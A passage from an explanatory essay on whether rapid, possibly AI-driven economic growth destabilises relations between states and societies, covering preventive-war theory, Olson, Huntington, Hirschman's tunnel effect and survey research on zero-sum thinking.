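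Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose that war would destroy 20% of the income, and that the rising country's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 60%. If the declining country attacks now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 80%, or 56% of the original income. If it waits, its rival can demand what it would expect to win in a war, which is 60% of 80%, or 48%. That would leave the declining country with 52%, so it attacks.

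Both countries would be better off if the rising one promised to take only 40%, and it would gladly do so, since a war now would give it just 24%. But both know in advance that it could get 48% once it was stronger, so the declining country can't rely on the promise. War can therefore break out even if neither country is unusually greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an attack.

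Powell names unequal economic growth as one source of such shifts. If two countries start out the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster one will have 91% of their joint output after ten years. That is slightly more than the greedy party tried to seize in the earlier example, and the country gets it without taking anything from anyone. With growth rates of 4% and 2%, it would have only 55%. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause preventive war have been extremely rare. That is reassuring about ordinary growth, but explosive growth in one country would be such a shift.

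Monteiro and Debs are more worried about a strong country trying to stop a rival from growing. If the strong country cuts its rival off from the resources it needs, the rival may choose a war it will probably lose, because peace offers it no way to develop. They use this to explain why Germany and Japan went to war against stronger powers in the Second World War. American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are a similar but far milder constraint.

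Abundance could in principle solve the commitment problem. If war would forfeit a thousandfold increase, the declining country in the example should prefer any share of the future total above about 0.06% to fighting for 56% of the present one, so its rival would need to concede very little. But this no longer works if the declining country expects to win the growth for itself by attacking, or if it fears that a dominant rival would leave it with nothing.

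As another remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising country give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals take territory to match their own gains. With AI, the equivalent might be sharing chips or models.

### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is a standard example of preventive thinking. Russia was building up its army and railways, and German leaders expected it to be much stronger within a few years. According to Mental Floss, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister in May 1914 that there was no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still "more or less pass the test". The historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi writes that the army had advocated such a war since 1912 and saw 1914 as its opportunity.

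Fearon argues that Germany had reason to worry even if Russia never attacked. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders feared would destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war, but there was little point because nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had become stronger.

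Fearon does not think this logic produced the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and fear of Russia's rise mainly made them readier to take the risk. The other powers' behaviour is harder to explain. Snyder (2014) points out in *Better Now Than Later* that all the great powers on the continent saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, but if time was on Russia's side, Russia should have wanted to wait. According to a review by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg also found preventive thinking among Russian and French leaders.

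German leaders were also reacting to a rival's growing army, and economic growth mattered to them mostly because it helped pay for that army. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain responded by settling its disputes with the United States. So a rival's growth doesn't have to lead to war, but it is more dangerous when the two countries already expect to fight.

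### Preventive war over AI

Several writers have recently applied this reasoning to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists faster economic growth as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It recommends that American policymakers run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but warns that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant.

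In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney combines the hope of abundance with Fearon's commitment problem. Other countries would much rather share in the wealth from superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) than risk a nuclear war to stop its development. But Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not become too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promises. A reader replied by putting the odds of this below 10%, arguing that even very advanced AI would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces.

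In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. Governments often do this by putting something valuable at stake, such as money or their reputation. But Patell and Guest observe that if AI brings massive growth, sums that look very large today might seem trivial later. Abundance would then make breaking a promise less of a sacrifice, just as it does sharing. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders can change their minds or lose office. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether AI can bring dominance, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

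Fearon himself doubts that AI will make preventive war rational. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The other side could use decoys or new ways to deliver its weapons, and nobody could test a perfect first strike in advance. A country that can destroy some of its attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however rich the attacker becomes. Powell's condition also weighs against preventive war, because no shift in power would make starting a war worthwhile if it would destroy half or more of what the two sides are dividing.

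However, Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. An attack on an AI project also need not begin with nuclear weapons. A cyberattack on a data centre might destroy very little, so by Powell's reasoning a country would find such an attack worthwhile even to prevent a small shift in power. Sabotage is therefore more likely than invasion as a response to a rival's AI-driven growth, but the victim could still retaliate and start a larger war.

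## Why rapid growth might destabilise a society: Olson, Huntington, Polanyi and Hirschman

Growth can shift power between groups within a country as well as between states, and a group that is losing power may fight to keep it. In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, Mancur Olson (1963) built on this to argue that rapid growth was more likely to unsettle a country than to calm it. American governments were then spending heavily on foreign aid in the belief that prosperity would keep poor countries peaceful and prevent communists from taking power. Olson quoted a president of the World Bank and Richard Nixon to show how common that belief was.

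Olson used "instability" to mean major upheaval, such as the French Revolution or Castro's takeover of Cuba. He did not count the frequent changes of cabinet in France's Third Republic, because much the same politicians stayed in power, or Latin America's routine coups, because they often left policy unchanged.

### Olson's restless winners and losers

In a traditional society, people's class, caste, family or guild largely determines where they belong and who will help them in bad times. Rapid growth pulls people out of these groups. Olson expected these déclassé, or displaced, people to cause trouble whether they were moving up or down, according to an essay in *The American Interest* about his article.

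The losers from rapid growth are angry for obvious reasons, and the winners are angry because money alone doesn't give them rank. A merchant may become richer than the local aristocrats but find that they still hold all the offices and won't let him marry their daughters. Olson called this an "(almost Marxian) 'contradiction'" between the new distribution of economic power and the old distribution of prestige and political power. Growth also draws people into cities, where agitators can reach a crowd more easily and new ideas spread faster.

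Friedman expects people who are getting ahead to become more relaxed about others, but Olson expects some of them to become more demanding. If Olson is right, sharing the gains widely would reduce unrest but not remove it.

### How the average can double while the median falls

Olson also argued that rapid growth can make many people poorer, perhaps even most. In an invented example, an economy of five households grows at about 7% a year for ten years, doubling its total income. Figures are in thousands of dollars, adjusted for inflation.

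| Household | Income before | Income after ten years | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | 50 | 55 | 36% | 20% |
| Trader who opens a mill | 30 | 170 | 21% | 61% |
| Handloom weaver | 25 | 15 | 18% | 5% |
| Tenant farmer | 20 | 18 | 14% | 6% |
| Farm labourer who moves to the mill | 15 | 22 | 11% | 8% |
| **Average** | **28** | **56** | | |
| **Median** | **25** | **22** | | |

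The weaver and the farmer have lost outright. The landowner and the mill hand earn more than they did, but their shares have shrunk, and Olson thought people in that position might also feel that growth had hurt them. Only the mill owner has a larger share, and he may wonder why the landowner still sits in parliament and he doesn't.

Three of the five households are better off than before, but the median has fallen because the middle household used to be the weaver's and is now the mill hand's. This economy therefore meets Friedman's condition that most people gain if we follow each household over time, but not if we compare medians.

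Olson also argued that living standards might fall because rapid growth requires a lot of investment, which leaves less to consume. A country that raises investment from 10% to 20% of its output has to cut consumption from 90% to 80%, or by a ninth. This is the weakest part of his case. If output then grows at 7% a year, consumption recovers in less than two years, and Olson himself noted that the rich probably do most of the saving.

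The other reason is inflation, which often accompanies rapid growth. If wages rise by 8% in a year when prices rise by 12%, a family earns more but can buy nearly 4% less. The economists Reuben Kessel and Armen Alchian had denied that wages usually lag behind prices, but Olson found their evidence unpersuasive. He added that countries with no experience of mass unemployment were unlikely to have institutions to soften it.

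### His advice, and its limits

Olson concluded that the United States should promote slow, steady improvement. He thought it should help very poor countries build up their governments and civil society, and avoid putting large sums into countries that were about to industrialise, since the money would speed up a change that was already abrupt. He preferred the example of Victorian Britain to that of Russia under its last tsar.

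Slow development can also be dangerous. Olson himself quotes Alexander Gerschenkron, who blamed the Russian Revolution on the country's late industrialisation, because the delay had let social tensions build up. Russia industrialised both late and fast, so we can't tell from its history whether the delay or the speed caused the revolution.

Olson thought it would be absurd "to attempt to explain political instability through economic growth alone". He conceded that even if every period of rapid growth had brought unrest, something else happening at the same time might have caused it. He also expected his thesis to apply much better to poor countries than to rich ones, where institutions have had practice in adjusting to change. He expected it to fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least well. This is a reason to be cautious about using his thesis to predict the effects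 of AI in America, although institutions in rich countries have never had to adjust to growth of 30% a year.

### Huntington on schools, cities and weak governments

Five years later, the political scientist Samuel Huntington took up the argument in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He argued that disorder results when political demands grow faster than the institutions that could handle them, and he blamed the coups and insurgencies of the 1950s and 1960s on this. As people move to cities, learn to read and listen to the radio, they become aware of politics and start to make demands. Parties, courts and civil services take much longer to develop.

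Huntington argued that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability", and that poor countries are more violent than rich ones because they are modernizing. If so, countries partway through modernization should be less stable than those at either end, and his literacy figures roughly fit that prediction. About 96% of the countries where 25% to 60% of people could read were unstable, compared with 22% of those where more than 90% could. The figure was 50% for countries where less than 10% could read, but that group included only six countries.

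Huntington also had evidence linking faster change to instability. One measure combined the rates of change in schooling, urbanisation, radio ownership, national income and other indicators between 1935 and 1962. Across 67 countries, it had a correlation of 0.65 with political instability between 1955 and 1961, on a scale where 1 means that two measures rise in perfect step. Countries with more children in primary school had fewer revolutions, but countries where enrolment was rising quickly were less stable.

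These comparisons are between countries at about the same time, so they can't rule out that something else made some countries both change quickly and become unstable. The periods of change and unrest also overlap, and income is only one part of the combined measure. Huntington was more cautious than Olson about blaming growth itself, because a growing economy can satisfy some of the new demands and gives ambitious people alternatives to plotting coups. India grew slowly in the 1950s but was fairly stable, which he credited to the Congress Party, whereas Venezuela grew very fast and was unstable.

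Huntington thought education made discontent more dangerous. Disaffected university graduates prepare revolutions, he wrote, while people who left school after the primary years are more likely to commit arson or assault. In 1960, by one estimate, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and students were the main source of the country's unrest in the early 1960s. By this reasoning, an AI boom that put many lawyers and accountants out of work would be worrying even if other people's wages rose.

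Huntington's remedy, unlike Olson's, was to establish effective authority first and widen political participation later, which in practice could mean accepting a dictatorship. But outsiders find it hard to tell how strong a country's institutions are. On his first page Huntington listed the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as a country with strong, adaptable institutions, and 23 years later it collapsed. Francis Fukuyama observes in his foreword to the 2006 edition of Huntington's book that the world had far less political disorder after 1968 than before. Much of East Asia became stable while growing extremely fast. Huntington could reply that those countries had strong governments, but that would mean institutions matter more than the speed of growth.

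Huntington's critics also doubted that discontent is enough to bring down a government. In a reply to him, the sociologist Charles Tilly discussed the Sicilian revolution of 1848, in which Sicilians had many grievances but the rebels could not stay united. According to Tilly, the leaders tried to introduce modest liberal reforms while others demanded land. The revolution's National Guard dissolved as the king's troops advanced, and by May 1849 the old ruler was back in power.

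### Tocqueville and Davies on disappointed hopes

Olson and Huntington both drew on Alexis de Tocqueville, who had argued in 1856 that the French Revolution followed a period of growing prosperity. He claimed that discontent was greatest in the parts of France that had improved the most. In his view, people put up with hardship while it seems inevitable, but once some of it has gone they find the rest unbearable. He thought a bad government was in most danger when it began to reform. Olson cited this account approvingly but acknowledged that many scholars disputed it.

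In 1962 the political scientist James Davies proposed a more exact version. He argued that revolution is most likely when a long period of improvement gives way to a short, sharp decline. His theory is called the J-curve because living standards plotted over time look like a J lying face down. In his account, expectations keep rising after living standards start to fall, and people revolt when the gap between the two becomes intolerable. France in 1789 fits Davies's theory at least as well as Tocqueville's, because a bad harvest the year before had sharply raised the price of bread.

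Olson did not regard Davies as a rival. He said that he was explaining why growth causes instability, and that Davies was explaining when revolutions break out. But a government that followed Olson would worry during the boom, while one that followed Davies would worry about the crash.

### Polanyi on the speed of change

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi had already argued, in *The Great Transformation* (1944), that the speed of change can matter as much as its direction. His main example was enclosure in England, where landlords fenced off common land, often to graze sheep, and drove villagers from their homes. Tudor and early Stuart governments passed laws against it. Polanyi argued that these laws, which historians had dismissed as futile because enclosure went ahead anyway, slowed it down and so gave the people it displaced time to find other work.

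A simple calculation shows why the speed of change might matter so much. Suppose that 100,000 people lose their livelihoods and the economy can find new work for 5,000 of them a year. If the losses are spread evenly over twenty years, everyone can move straight into a new job. If they happen over five years, 75,000 people are still out of work at the end, and the last of them wait another fifteen years for a job. The economy ends up the same in both cases. However, faster growth might also create jobs more quickly, so the economy might absorb more than 5,000 people a year.

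Polanyi also expected people to organise against markets that threatened their way of life. Workers formed unions and pressed for factory laws, while farmers and manufacturers asked for tariffs. He saw the fascism of the 1930s as a disastrous outcome of the same conflict. His claim about the Tudors is hard to check because we can't observe an England where the Crown left enclosure alone. But his distinction is useful for thinking about a new technology, since a government may be able to influence how fast it spreads even if it can't stop it.

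| Writer | When unrest should come | A prediction the others do not share |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | During the boom | The newly rich join in, because they lack rank and power to match their money |
| Huntington | When new groups enter politics faster than institutions can absorb them | Rapid schooling can cause unrest even without growth |
| Tocqueville | When life improves and a harsh government starts to reform | The regions that have improved most rebel first |
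| Davies | Just after a long boom ends | A boom that continues is fairly safe |
| Polanyi | When people lose their livelihoods faster than they can find new ones | People of every class, including employers, demand protection from markets |

### Choosing cases by how they ended

Most of these writers started from famous revolutions and looked at what preceded them. This can make growth look dangerous even when it isn't. Suppose we examine 200 decades from various countries, 150 of growth and 50 of stagnation. Revolutions break out in 6 of the growing decades, or 4%, and in 4 of the stagnant ones, or 8%. A historian who studies only the ten revolutions will find that most of them followed growth, even though revolutions were half as likely in growing decades.

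Olson is open to this objection. The American Interest calls his use of examples "rather haphazard" and some of his points silly. For instance, he counted the rise of the Communist vote in Czechoslovakia during the 1950s boom as evidence, even though the regime controlled the elections. Huntington did better because he included countries that stayed quiet in his comparisons.

A fairer test has to include years without a revolution. *Income Growth and Revolutions* (Knutsen 2014) used data on 150 countries from 1919 to 2003 to estimate how growth affects the chance of a revolution. Low short-term growth made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely. Revolutions were also more frequent after J-curves, in which a long period of growth ends in an economic crisis. Davies had predicted this, but the effect was largely due to the crisis, and the earlier growth added little.

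This is strong evidence against the idea that a boom is usually the most dangerous time, but weaker evidence against a slower version of Olson's argument, in which growth breaks up the old order over decades and a later slump sets off the revolt. The unrest may also have caused some of the low growth.

Averages may also be the wrong measure. The American Interest compares the problem to the Comet, the first passenger jet, which landed safely on nearly every flight, but engineers still needed to understand the few crashes. That is a fair reason to study Russia or Germany closely, but it doesn't help identify the dangerous cases in advance. Doing that requires explaining why so many countries have grown quickly without a revolution.

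### The tunnel effect

The economist Albert Hirschman offered an explanation for why people sometimes put up with being left behind. He had shared the optimism of the 1950s about poor countries, and wanted to understand why some that seemed to be doing well, such as Nigeria and Pakistan, had since fallen into civil war. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) compares such a country to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way.

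A driver is stuck in the left lane when the cars in the right lane begin to move. He is still not moving, but he cheers up because he assumes the jam has cleared and his turn will come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect that somebody is cheating. Eventually he and the drivers around him may become angry enough to cross the double line.

Hirschman called the early good mood the tunnel effect. A neighbour's better job is a reason for envy, but it is also good news about the economy, and for a while the news can outweigh the envy even in people who aren't generous. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half the residents said their own lives had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most said that the growth of industry had benefited people like themselves, usually because friends or other Brazilians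 had found work.

The optimists and the pessimists could therefore both be right about the same country at different times. Hirschman was more optimistic than Friedman about the early years, since he thought people could be patient without any gains of their own. But he compared this patience to a loan that falls due. People can become angry simply because too much time has passed, even without a recession. A government gets no warning, and years of calm may have made it complacent.

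The people who are getting ahead may go through the same stages in reverse. At first they resent the old elite for refusing to accept them, as Olson said, and they settle down only later. Hirschman thought the most dangerous time was when those left behind had lost hope and the newly successful were still angry.

### How faster growth changes the reaction

Michael Rothschild, who wrote the paper's mathematical appendix, put this into a simple model. One group's income stays flat while the other group's grows at a rate g. In slightly simplified notation, the contentment of the people left behind changes after t years by

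g × t × (k × e^(−ht) − b).

Here k is how strongly they at first expect to share in the others' success, h is how fast that hope fades, and b is how much they envy the others. They become happier at first if k is greater than b. If they feel any envy, they end up less happy than they were at the start.

In this illustration, hope starts three times as strong as envy (k = 0.6, b = 0.2) and halves about every seven years (h = 0.1). The units are arbitrary.

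| Years | Change in contentment if the others' incomes grow 3% a year | If they grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | +22 |
| 10 | +1 | +5 |
| 15 | −3 | −26 |
| 20 | −7 | −62 |

In this model, contentment peaks around the fifth year and returns to its starting level after about eleven years, whichever growth rate we choose. Faster growth makes both the early hope and the later resentment about nine times as strong.

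That result assumes that people lose hope only because time passes. They might also lose it because they can see how far behind they are. After five years, the successful group's incomes would be 16% higher at the slower rate and nearly four times as high at the faster one. Hirschman and Rothschild mention that the strength of the effect could depend on the size of the gap. If so, very fast growth could make people lose patience much sooner.

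### When patience lasts

People left behind by growth will be patient only if they can imagine themselves in the place of those getting ahead. Hirschman therefore thought that the most important condition for patience was a fairly united society. If nearly all the gains go to one ethnic group, religion or region, or if foreigners own most of the growing businesses, everyone else is likely to suspect exploitation from the start. A shared experience such as a war or revolution can make people more patient. Close families can too, because parents may be content to wait if they expect their children to do well and look after them.

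How people explain others' success also matters. People who put it down to luck can hope to be lucky next time, but those who put it down to favouritism have no reason to wait. Hirschman thought this gave market economies an advantage over centrally planned ones, where people can blame the government for who gets what. He expected a market economy to lose some of that advantage as large firms came to dominate it, even if inequality did not increase. The same argument would apply to an AI boom if people believed a few companies had arranged it for their own benefit.

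Hirschman concluded from this that a united country may face a more violent reaction when people's patience runs out, because it can let inequality grow for longer. He acknowledged that he had reached this by deduction and left it to historians to check. Of the countries he discusses, people in Nigeria and Pakistan never had much patience with inequality, while people in Brazil and Mexico had it and lost it. These two situations are difficult to tell apart in advance, which limits how much the theory can predict.

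### The evidence from Russia

Russia after communism offered an unusual chance to test the idea because people's fortunes were rising and falling quickly. In *Who wants to redistribute?*, Ravallion and Lokshin (2000) used a representative survey of about 7,000 adults from October 1996. Respondents said whether the government should act to reduce the incomes of the rich and what they expected to happen to their own standard of living. The analysis accounted for how much each household consumed, whether its consumption had been rising, and other differences such as age, schooling and fear of losing a job.

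About 72% of the sample wanted the government to act, as did about 85% of the poorest tenth. Ravallion and Lokshin found that expectations mattered as well as present income. Support was high even among well-off people who thought their lives were about to get worse, but low among those who expected to do better still. It was lowest among people whose consumption had been rising and who expected it to keep rising.

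This supports part of Hirschman's theory, that people judge inequality by where they think they are heading. Expectations made the biggest difference among well-off Russians. It is weaker evidence about the poor, the people he cared about most, because poor Russians mostly wanted action against the rich whatever they expected. Russia's economy was also in a deep slump, so the evidence mainly shows how people react to the fear of becoming worse off.

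The survey also did not show that other people's success gives people hope. *When information dominates comparison*, a study of 4,685 Russians between 1994 and 2000, comes closer to showing this. People were more satisfied with their lives when others similar to them had higher incomes. Most research elsewhere had found the opposite. In a very unstable economy, people seem to have treated a colleague's success as useful information about their own prospects.

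The hope of a higher income may matter less in a calmer economy. In *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, Benabou and Ok proved that most people can be poorer than average today and still correctly expect above-average incomes later, which would give them a reason to oppose redistribution. But their preliminary look at American data suggested that this hope had less influence than the desire for insurance against bad luck.

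Russians' later attitudes suggest that patience is hard to restore. Between 1992 and 2019 the official poverty rate fell from 33.5% to 12.3%, and most people became better off. Yet Mareeva, Slobodenyuk and Anikin, in *Support for reducing inequality in the new Russia*, found that demand for the government to narrow income gaps was at its highest since 1992. More than 90% of Russians thought income was distributed unfairly, including most people with high incomes.

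In their 2019 survey of 1,626 people, neither having moved up in the previous five years nor expecting to move up in the next ten made a clear difference to that demand. Only expectations for the coming year still mattered after allowing for views on fairness. People who thought their finances would get worse had 2.6 times the odds of wanting the government to act, compared with people who expected no change. About half of all Russians expected their finances to worsen, so confidence was low in 2019. Still, Mareeva and colleagues attribute the demand mainly to a shared belief that the gaps are too large and unfair, which a decade of rising incomes in the 2000s had not changed.

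## Whether people who grow up with growth see life as less zero-sum

A decade of rising incomes did little to soften Russians' views of inequality, but many of them had grown up under communism. Growth may have more influence on people who are still learning how the world works. Friedman's argument that rising living standards make people more generous is about adults who compare their lives with their own past. Children in a growing economy may also learn early that one person can gain without someone else losing.

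### The image of limited good

The idea goes back to the anthropologist George Foster, who worked in Tzintzuntzan, a village in the Mexican state of Michoacán. In *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965), he argued that the villagers behaved as if everything worth having came in a fixed quantity, including health, friendship and honour as well as land and money, so that if one family got ahead, another must be losing, even if nobody could tell which. No villager described this outlook to him. He inferred it because it explained habits that otherwise looked odd.

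Families that did well hid it or spent the surplus on a fiesta. Potters who had learned a technique from a neighbour insisted that they had invented it themselves. When someone suddenly became rich, people said he had found buried treasure. But they generally didn't resent men who came home with wages from the United States, since that money had plainly not come from anyone in the village.

Foster thought the villagers' belief was reasonable. Land was scarce, farming methods had barely changed for centuries, and extra work produced little extra income. He wrote that a peasant who thinks he can get ahead only at another's expense is "usually very near the truth". The belief becomes wrong when the economy starts to grow, and Foster expected people to notice. He thought they would acquire initiative "in short order" once they saw that it was rewarded and that their neighbours wouldn't punish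 it. He also worried, much as Davies did, that their new expectations might exceed their opportunities.

### Older and younger Americans

Foster called his evidence illustrative, and most of it came from poor villages. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, looked for the same outlook in a rich country. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023, and asked how far they agreed with four statements:

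- When one ethnic group gets richer, the country's other groups generally pay for it.
- If people without American citizenship do better, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of the others.

Democrats agreed more than Republicans with the statements about ethnic groups, trade and income, while Republicans agreed more with the one about citizenship. But people who agreed with any one statement tended to agree with the others, so Chinoy and colleagues combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most zero-sum. The average was 0.51, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 0.21.

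Older Americans scored lower on zero-sum thinking than younger ones, and they also grew up when incomes were rising faster. Before 1970, the incomes of the poorer half of the population grew by between 12% and 88% a decade. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from a 5% fall to a 14% rise. Chinoy and colleagues used the poorer half because large gains at the very top can pull up the average. Their measure is therefore close to what Friedman means by broad-based growth. The less the poorer half's incomes grew during a generation's first 20 years, the more zero-sum that generation's thinking tends to be today.

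This pattern can't show that growth was the cause, because the Americans who grew up during the post-war boom are now old, and people may become less zero-sum as they age. *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* (Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz, 2025) presents evidence that they do. In the first of four experiments, people aged 65 to 80 scored 3.5 on a seven-point scale of zero-sum belief, compared with 4.4 for people aged 18 to 30. Later experiments linked part of the gap to the older group's more positive outlook and fewer money troubles.

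Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz then compared answers from the late 1990s and the early 2010s in the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. They concluded that ageing makes people less zero-sum and that later generations start out more zero-sum. A co-author, Boaz Keysar, told UChicago News that the team had no real explanation for the difference between generations.

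The article's finding about year of birth may not need an explanation. Its text says that being born a year later raises a person's score by 0.023 on a ten-point scale, but its regression table gives the figure as minus 0.023, and only the negative sign is consistent with the rest of the equation. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Age and year of birth add up to the survey year, so two survey rounds provide very little information for separating their effects, and the same problem affects the estimate for ageing. Worldwide, people aged 18 to 37 averaged 4.71 and those aged 58 to 77 averaged 4.59, so there is hardly a gap to explain unless the two effects cancel out.

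### The test across countries

Comparing countries that boomed at different times is a better way to separate the effect of growing up with growth from the effect of age. A South Korean and an Argentine both born in 1970 are the same age, but South Korea's economy grew rapidly during their childhoods and Argentina's did not.

Chinoy and colleagues used the same World Values Survey question, which asks respondents to place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". They rescaled the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most zero-sum, and matched 91,029 of them to the average yearly growth in GDP per person in the respondent's country during the respondent's first 20 years of life.

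This fixed-effects analysis compares people from the same country in the same survey round and adjusts for year of birth, age and gender. In effect, it tests whether South Koreans who grew up during the boom differ from older South Koreans by more than the same generations differ in other countries.

People who grow up with faster economic growth see life as less zero-sum, on average. One extra percentage point of growth in every year of childhood goes with a zero-sum score about 0.004 lower. This is based on a slope of −0.372 (standard error 0.099), with 1% growth counted as 0.01. The 95% range for the slope is roughly −0.57 to −0.18, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

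| Extra growth in each of the first 20 years | Predicted change in score (0 to 1) | 95% range | Steps on the original ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | −0.004 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.03 |
| 4 points (say, 6% instead of 2%) | −0.015 | −0.007 to −0.023 | 0.13 |
| 28 points (30% instead of 2%) | −0.10 | −0.05 to −0.16 | 0.94 |

These effects are small. If two countries start equally rich and one grows at 6% a year for 20 years while the other grows at 2%, the first ends up more than twice as rich. Yet the answers of people who grew up in the two countries differ by only about an eighth of a step on the response scale, or roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation. Childhood growth therefore explains very little of why people disagree about whether life is zero-sum.

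The true effect of broad-based growth might be larger, because GDP per person, unlike the American figures for the poorer half, includes gains that most families never saw. The survey question is also a crude measure. When Chinoy and colleagues asked it of 8,801 of their American respondents, the answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the four-question index.

If we extend the line to explosive growth, as in the last row of the table, the predicted change is still only about a third of a standard deviation. That figure is unreliable, because the growth rates in the comparison run from roughly −5% to 5% a year, and no respondent grew up with anything like 30%. If people soon get used to growth, the effect might level off long before 30%. If Olson was right about how rapid growth affects people's place in society, the effect could even reverse. The slope is also a poor guide to a boom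 whose gains go mostly to owners of capital, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

### Growth or something that came with it

Growth often accelerates just after a government has ended a war, opened the country to trade or built a lot of schools, and any of these could make children see life as less zero-sum. The analysis has no instrumental variable to separate the effect of growth from the effects of such changes. An adult's answers can't have caused the economic growth during her childhood, but her parents' outlook might have contributed to both. Parents who expect to gain from dealing with strangers may trade and invest more, and also pass that expectation on to their children.

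Chinoy and colleagues have more detailed evidence about families, but it concerns whether they moved up relative to other families. They asked people to place their household's income on a five-step scale, from far below to far above that of other families at the time, and to do the same for the households in which they, their fathers and their paternal grandfathers had grown up. Americans who had climbed one step above their parents scored about 0.022 lower on the zero-sum index. A step climbed in either of the two previous generations was associated with a similar difference.

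However, these steps measure rank, which growth cannot raise for everyone. The result supports the idea that personal success makes people see life as less zero-sum, but it doesn't show that a general rise in living standards would do the same. To test that, researchers would need to know how each family's living standard had changed in absolute terms.

The studies also disagree about people who move down. Chinoy and colleagues found that Americans who had fallen below their great-grandparents' position were not clearly more zero-sum. In that case, more movement in both directions would make Americans less zero-sum on average. Liu and Stutzer, in *The Role of Social Mobility Experience in Zero-Sum Beliefs*, used data from many countries and measured mobility by education instead of remembered income. They found more zero-sum belief in groups where more people had less education than their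 parents, though only among men. If that is right, a boom that pushed many men below their fathers' position could make them more zero-sum even as GDP grew rapidly.

### Zero-sum thinking is not the same as hostility

Less zero-sum thinking does not necessarily mean a kinder politics. In the American survey, people who thought in more zero-sum terms wanted tighter limits on immigration, but they also wanted more redistribution from rich to poor, universal health care, and affirmative action for women and Black Americans. These links remained when Chinoy and colleagues allowed for income, education and party, and the link with immigration was the weakest.

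The link between zero-sum thinking and support for redistribution was stronger among people with high incomes than among the poorest, and the link with support for gender equality was stronger among men than among women, so self-interest doesn't explain these links. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that someone who believes the rich got their money at others' expense sees redistribution as correcting a harm.

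If growth makes people less zero-sum, and if these links are causal, growth should make people friendlier to immigrants but less willing to tax the rich to help the poor. The second effect would be a problem for Friedman, who expected growth to make people more generous to both groups. He could reply that someone who sees less exploitation may oppose a tax without being ungenerous, but he counted support for welfare programmes as a sign of moral progress.

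Zero-sum beliefs can also be accurate. Black Americans had the highest average zero-sum score of any racial group, and those who knew of an enslaved ancestor scored slightly higher still. Slavery enriched one group at another's expense. People whose families lived through slavery and the segregation that followed have good reason to suspect that others' gains will mean losses for them.

An experiment in Britain casts doubt on whether the links between zero-sum views and policy views are causal. Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026), in *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, randomly divided 2,116 adults into two main groups. One group recalled a time when one person's success had required someone else to lose, and the other recalled a time when several people had succeeded together. Short role-playing exercises reinforced each message. The first group then scored 0.25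 standard deviations higher on a scale of zero-sum views.

Participants could then give part of a £1 bonus to a charity that fights poverty abroad. Recalling someone losing out, which had made people more zero-sum, also made them less likely to give. It had no clear effect on what they said about aid, trade or migration. The effect on these small donations was the opposite of what the correlation across the whole sample would suggest, since people with more zero-sum views expressed more support for redistribution between countries, much as Chinoy and colleagues found for redistribution within the United States.

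The reduction in giving fits the view that zero-sum thinking makes people less cooperative, at least towards strangers abroad. It also means the survey correlations are a poor basis for predicting how politics would change if growth altered people's outlook.

### Recessions in early adulthood

*Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014) found that people who had lived through a recession when young were more likely to think that success depends more on luck than on effort. They also supported more redistribution and tended to vote for left-wing parties, and the effect lasted for many years.

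Giuliano and Spilimbergo based the American part of this work on surveys from 1972 to 2010. Recessions hit some regions harder than others, so people of the same age had different experiences. This helps to rule out explanations such as ageing or a change in national culture, an advantage over comparing generations, although regions that suffer recessions may differ in other ways. The researchers also found supporting evidence in a long-running study of Americans who were high school seniors in 1972, and in survey data from 37 countries that had suffered economic disasters at different times.

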